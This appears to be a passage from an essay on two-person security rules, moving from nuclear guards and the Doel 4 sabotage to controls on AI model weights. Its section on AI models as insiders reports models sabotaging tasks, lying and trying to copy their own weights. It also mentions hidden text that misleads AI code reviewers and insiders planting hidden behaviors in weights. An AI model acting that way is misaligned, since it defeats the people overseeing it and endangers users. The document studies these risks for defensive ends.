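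The choice between these formulas makes little difference for a two-person rule. If the guards' chances of success combine independently, Sagan's figures give an 84 percent chance of success with two guards, 83 percent with three and 76 percent with four. Bunn's 0.85 version gives 87 percent with two. A second guard is an improvement over one on either view, and the disagreement is about the effect of adding more. However, both calculations concern guards facing an outside attack and leave out the chance that the added guard is a traitor.

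Bunn's other reply, which bears more directly on insiders, was that a very small guard force may not have enough people to put two on every critical task, so adding guards can make a two-person rule possible. He noted that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. Apostolakis (2004) went further, arguing in *Redundancy and nuclear security* that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security. According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, one of his doubts was that an added guard, unlike a spare engine, cannot necessarily do the whole job. This objection is weaker for two-person teams, because each member must be able to recognize a wrong act in the task at hand.

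Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation in which managers kept hiring guards until security reached a target. When the simulation included common-mode error, security rose and then fell before reaching the target. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not cause a decline, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The simulation used no field data, and the result depends on the assumption that the site's capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. The result supports expanding screening and supervision along with the workforce, but it does not show that a second person is a bad idea.

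### When one person can act alone

On August 5, 2014, the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium shut down automatically after its steam turbine lost lubricating oil. Someone had manually opened a valve meant to drain the oil into an emergency tank during a fire. About 65,000 liters ran out in 37 minutes, and repairs cost an estimated 30 million euros, according to VRT NWS's *Enquiry into Doel 4 sabotage centres on terrorism*. The damage was confined to the non-nuclear part of the plant. Regulators thought a worker had probably done it deliberately, as World Nuclear News reported in *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014). The operator, Electrabel, said no outsiders had got in, but its spokesman would not say whether an employee could have caused the leak on purpose, according to Power Engineering's *Electrabel confirms Doel 4 nuclear power plant sabotage* (2014).

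The Belgian investigation ended inconclusively after about seven years. Investigators could establish what someone had done to the valve, but they had no witness who could identify the saboteur. A partner might have been that witness, or might have raised the alarm early enough to save the turbine. Neither is certain, because the saboteur may have had an accomplice.

Doel 4 also shows how hard it is to decide where a two-person rule should apply. The turbine hall contains no reactor, and workers need to reach a fire-safety valve quickly. Waiting for a partner during a fire could do more harm than the rule prevents. An alarm that sounded in the control room whenever someone touched the valve might work better. The Belgian regulator tightened security at all the country's nuclear power stations, as The Brussels Times reported in *The AFCN imposes stricter security measures for Belgian nuclear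 power stations*.

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency. That month the agency's director, General Keith Alexander, told the House Intelligence Committee that the agency was working on a two-person rule for system administrators. Snowden had held a security clearance, so the agency was responding to the same problem as the nuclear services, which is that screening does not stop every insider. The decision shows that the agency's leaders found the argument for the rule convincing, but not that the rule works, because nobody outside the agency knows whether it has stopped another leak.

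A system administrator is also harder to watch than a technician with a wrench. One short command can copy thousands of files, and a partner looking at the same screen may not understand it before it has run. For this kind of work, m could well be close to the value at which a second person is no help, unless the computer holds the command until the partner has read and approved it.

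## Applying the rule to AI model weights

A computer can hold a command until a second person approves it, so designers can apply the two-person rule to data as well as rooms. AI companies have begun to do this for model weights. These numbers, learned in training, make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run it.

RAND, where Iklé had written about unauthorized detonations in 1958, published a report in 2024 on why AI model weights need unusual protection. The largest models take up a terabyte or more, which fits on a portable drive. Training reportedly cost $78 million in computing for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but a thief could run a stolen copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. A company cannot lock the weights away, because the people who train, study and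 serve a model need some access to them.

### The proposals of 2023 and 2024

*Frontier Model Security* (2023), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for "two-party control" of every system used to develop, train, host or deploy frontier AI models. Under this design, nobody has standing access to critical systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason and receives access for a limited time. This is two-party authorization, in which the coworker must approve the request but does not have to be present. Anthropic compared the design to two-key vaults and to review procedures in medicine, food and finance, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

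RAND drew directly on nuclear practice. After interviewing about 30 experts, it described five security levels, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers | What RAND asks for on insiders and second people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Limited, logged access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Closer logging; insiders are not yet in the threat model |
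| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a key executive, approve each full copy of the weights |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in most of their operations | Neither one person nor a pair can reach the hardware without further approval |
| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Nobody interacts with the system alone |

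SL5 includes the no-lone zone rule almost word for word. SL4 also requires people with direct access to the weights to undergo screening modeled on the US military's nuclear Personnel Reliability Program. Its rule against unapproved pairs also guards against collusion.

At SL3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. RAND offered these levels as benchmarks, not as a compliance standard. In 2024, it considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

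### What companies report

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a working version of the 2023 proposal. An employee who needs access to weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second party's authorization at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. The company had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Moving weights to networks with no outside connection was a future possibility, and the company still had to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

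Anthropic's two-party control has a narrower stated scope than a no-lone zone. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its 2025 safeguards had to stop, and defined them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. These people use the two-party control, and they are the kind of people a no-lone zone is meant to stop. Anthropic claimed that its control adds peer review and makes one compromised account less likely to expose the weights.

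Evidence about the other leading companies is less direct. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) models a generic AI developer from public materials, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The model includes multi-party access controls, hardware security keys and limits on outgoing data. Because it mixes documented controls with reasonable assumptions, it doesn't show what OpenAI or Google DeepMind has in place. The paper also found that the published material did not name who is responsible for setting access policy, which matters for a two-person rule because whoever sets the policy can exempt people from it.

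*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, requires two authorized people to be present at all times in "Red Zones", the shielded areas that contain every system with network access to the protected models. It also requires two people to authorize operations on the weights, at least one of whom must hold the highest of five clearances. People enter the zones through double-door vestibules that stop one person from slipping in behind another.

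OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the draft, but that does not commit their employers to it. The task force that produced the draft wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach that level. NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing its own security guidance that covers model weights.

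### Choosing what to control

As in a nuclear unit, the designer starts by listing what a lone person must not reach. The list should include researchers' working copies as well as the main file, since a copy may sit on a weaker server. It should also include compressed copies, because a model can still perform decently with four bits per number. The decryption keys, access-control software and logs belong on the list too, because someone who can change them can grant themselves access or hide having used it. Thiergart and colleagues suggest split knowledge as one way to enforce dual authorization.

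People can reach the weights in several ways, which need different controls:

- **Reading.** Most researchers need a model's outputs and not the numbers themselves. RAND suggests letting them run code on a server that limits what comes out, for example to one gigabyte per person a month. At that rate one person would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, or about eight years if a tenth of the data were enough. Fifty people acting together could remove that tenth in two months.
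- **Copying.** Each full copy needs its own approval, because the approvers must know where it is going and who will control it there.
- **Changing code.** Someone who cannot read the weights may be able to alter a program that can. Two people must approve the change, and no "force submit" button may get around them. At SL4, RAND also wants a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' computers cannot propose and approve a change overnight.
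- **Touching hardware.** Here the no-lone zone carries over almost unchanged. Two people in a server room can watch each other's hands.

The designer must also decide whether the second person approves the request or watches the session. An approver can stop a theft before it starts but knows only what the request describes, while a watcher sees what happens but may react too late. If approval opens a session lasting several hours, the engineer may then work alone, which the no-lone rule is meant to prevent. Having the second person approve one exact command prevents this, if the system runs only that command.

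The second person needs to understand the task, as the Air Force requires of its teams. This is hard with software. RAND gives the example of a program that returns a single weight on request. It looks harmless, but someone could run it repeatedly until they had the whole model. A manager who checks only that the request has a business reason would approve it. Even someone with a high clearance may be unable to read the code.

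Staff may be tempted to skip the second approval in an emergency, such as an outage at three in the morning. RAND allows no exception at SL5: staff must follow the security rules even while the service is down, and if they lose a key, the data it protects is permanently lost. Most companies may do better to let one person shut a system down or cut off access, but require two to restore it. Waiting for a second person could be dangerous during a theft, whereas a delayed restart usually costs only money. A hospital or power grid that depends on the model would need a different arrangement, such as a second approver always on call.

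### Moving a model to a new cluster

An engineer would need about 13 minutes to copy a one-terabyte model to a new cluster (a group of linked computers) over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection.

With solo access, the engineer logs in and runs the copy. A dishonest engineer could add another destination to the script and send a second copy to a rented server. The log may record this, but by the time anyone reads it, the weights are outside the company.

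Under two-party authorization, the engineer asks for four hours of access and names the new cluster. A colleague checks that the cluster exists and that the move is on the schedule, then approves. A hacker who had stolen only the engineer's password would probably fail, because the colleague would ask about an unexpected request. The dishonest engineer would get approval because the reason given is true, and would still have more than three and a half hours of access after the real transfer.

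In a watched session, a colleague sees each command and can cut the connection. This helps if the colleague knows the script being run and the transfer is slow enough to interrupt. If a long configuration file hides an extra destination for the weights, the colleague may watch the theft without recognizing it.

Combining the two would be safer. The engineer submits the exact script, with the source, the destination and a digital fingerprint of the file. The colleague reads it and approves only that version. The system then runs it without giving the engineer a general session, and both people check afterward that only the expected copy exists. Limits on outgoing data protect against anything they both miss. At SL3, several people, including an executive, must approve a full copy, so one colleague would not be enough. Under the draft SL5 standard, a transfer this large would go on encrypted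 physical media, which people would again have to guard as an object.

### Where the comparison fails

A thief can copy model weights without changing the original, so nothing goes missing, as it would if a warhead were stolen, and no seal shows the theft. Detecting the theft later can't undo it, as with a copied launch code, so prevention matters more for weights than for most weapon parts.

An engineer at home can also reach the weights remotely on a server on another continent, so two guards beside that server would see nothing unusual. The draft SL5 standard deals with this by bringing every access point inside a Red Zone, which makes access considerably less convenient.

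Even inside the building, checking who is present is a poor way to protect the weights. A no-lone zone is secure when it is empty and locked, but programs read the weights all day in an empty server room. Someone could change one of those programs on Monday so that it copies the weights on Saturday. The second person therefore has to be there when the code changes and check what the program will do later.

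Companies also lack the government's powers to investigate their staff. Thiergart and colleagues call their clearance system the strongest approximation of government vetting that is feasible for a private company, but leave open whether it is good enough. Weights are easier to protect than a launch code in one respect, because a terabyte is too much to memorize. A slow connection can therefore protect weights even when two insiders agree to steal them.

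### AI models as insiders

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, now hold some of this access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should treat such models as insiders. It defines an insider by authorized access and by actions that cause harm, whether deliberate or not. The paper points out that models already work on classified US military networks and that in research settings models have sabotaged tasks, lied and tried to copy their own weights. Most insider programs refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover models.

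Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that behavior in adversarial tests does not show what a model will do in ordinary use. Their claim that AI insiders are "functionally indistinguishable" from human ones is too strong to guide the design of controls. A company can test a model thousands of times and record everything it does, but controls used on people, such as interviews with neighbors and the threat of prison, do not work on a model. The paper's advice to test models adversarially, monitor them continuously and limit the harm they can do does not depend on the comparison being exact.

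The field has only begun to act on this. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned models a distinct insider threat but leave specific measures to later drafts. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked permission rules for AI agents as their third most important priority.

If an AI could count as the second party, it would help with the inattention that undermines human pairs, because it does not get bored and can read every line of a long script in seconds. In 2025, Anthropic was already using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files.

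However, an AI reviewer is not independent enough to guard access to weights. If an AI agent writes a script and another copy of the same model reviews it, both may have the same blind spot or bad goal. An attacker can also hide text in the code to mislead an AI reviewer. And a human who relies on the AI's verdict may stop reading carefully. Carlucci and colleagues list this automation bias among the ways safeguards can erode without any single failure.

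An AI can reasonably serve as an extra watcher that may block an operation but not approve one. It should not replace either of the two people. Likewise, if an engineer's agent asks for access and the engineer approves, only one person has made the decision, so someone else has to approve the request. That person can still make a mistake. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) warns that people may approve a request because they trust the AI behind it.

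### Objections

Applying the rule to model weights would slow research. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about measures that would greatly reduce productivity, and some saw no need to cut the number of people who have access down to the low tens. The usual solution is to apply the strict rules to as little work as possible. The draft SL5 standard keeps the weights in small enclaves and lets researchers experiment more freely outside them. That would spare many people, but not those who use popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings, because these tools need full access to the weights. The limits on transfers might also rule out training one model across several distant sites.

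Two-party authorization can stop both a dishonest employee and a hacker who has taken over an employee's account, because either would need a second person's approval. This partly answers another objection, that the most likely thief is a hacker in another country rather than an employee. But it doesn't stop a hacker who exploits a flaw in the server and never makes a request, so it would be a mistake for a company to spend its whole security budget on it.

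The research ideas behind a model may leak more easily than its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that an idea can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. These ideas are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Two-party authorization cannot stop an engineer from talking, so companies need to limit how many people know the whole method. The weights are still worth guarding because they give a thief a trained model, without the data and computing that someone who stole only the ideas would need to train one, and because they can reveal some of the ideas.

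The hardest objection to answer is that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. If so, preventing a theft may delay the thief by only those months. This is a good reason to relax the controls on older models once equally capable ones are public. For the newest models, a few months could still matter, particularly if a company is using one to automate its own AI research, the main case the SL5 draft is written for. The controls also protect against tampering. An insider who can alter the weights could plant a hidden behavior in a model that millions of people use, and the existence of comparable open-weight models would not protect those users.
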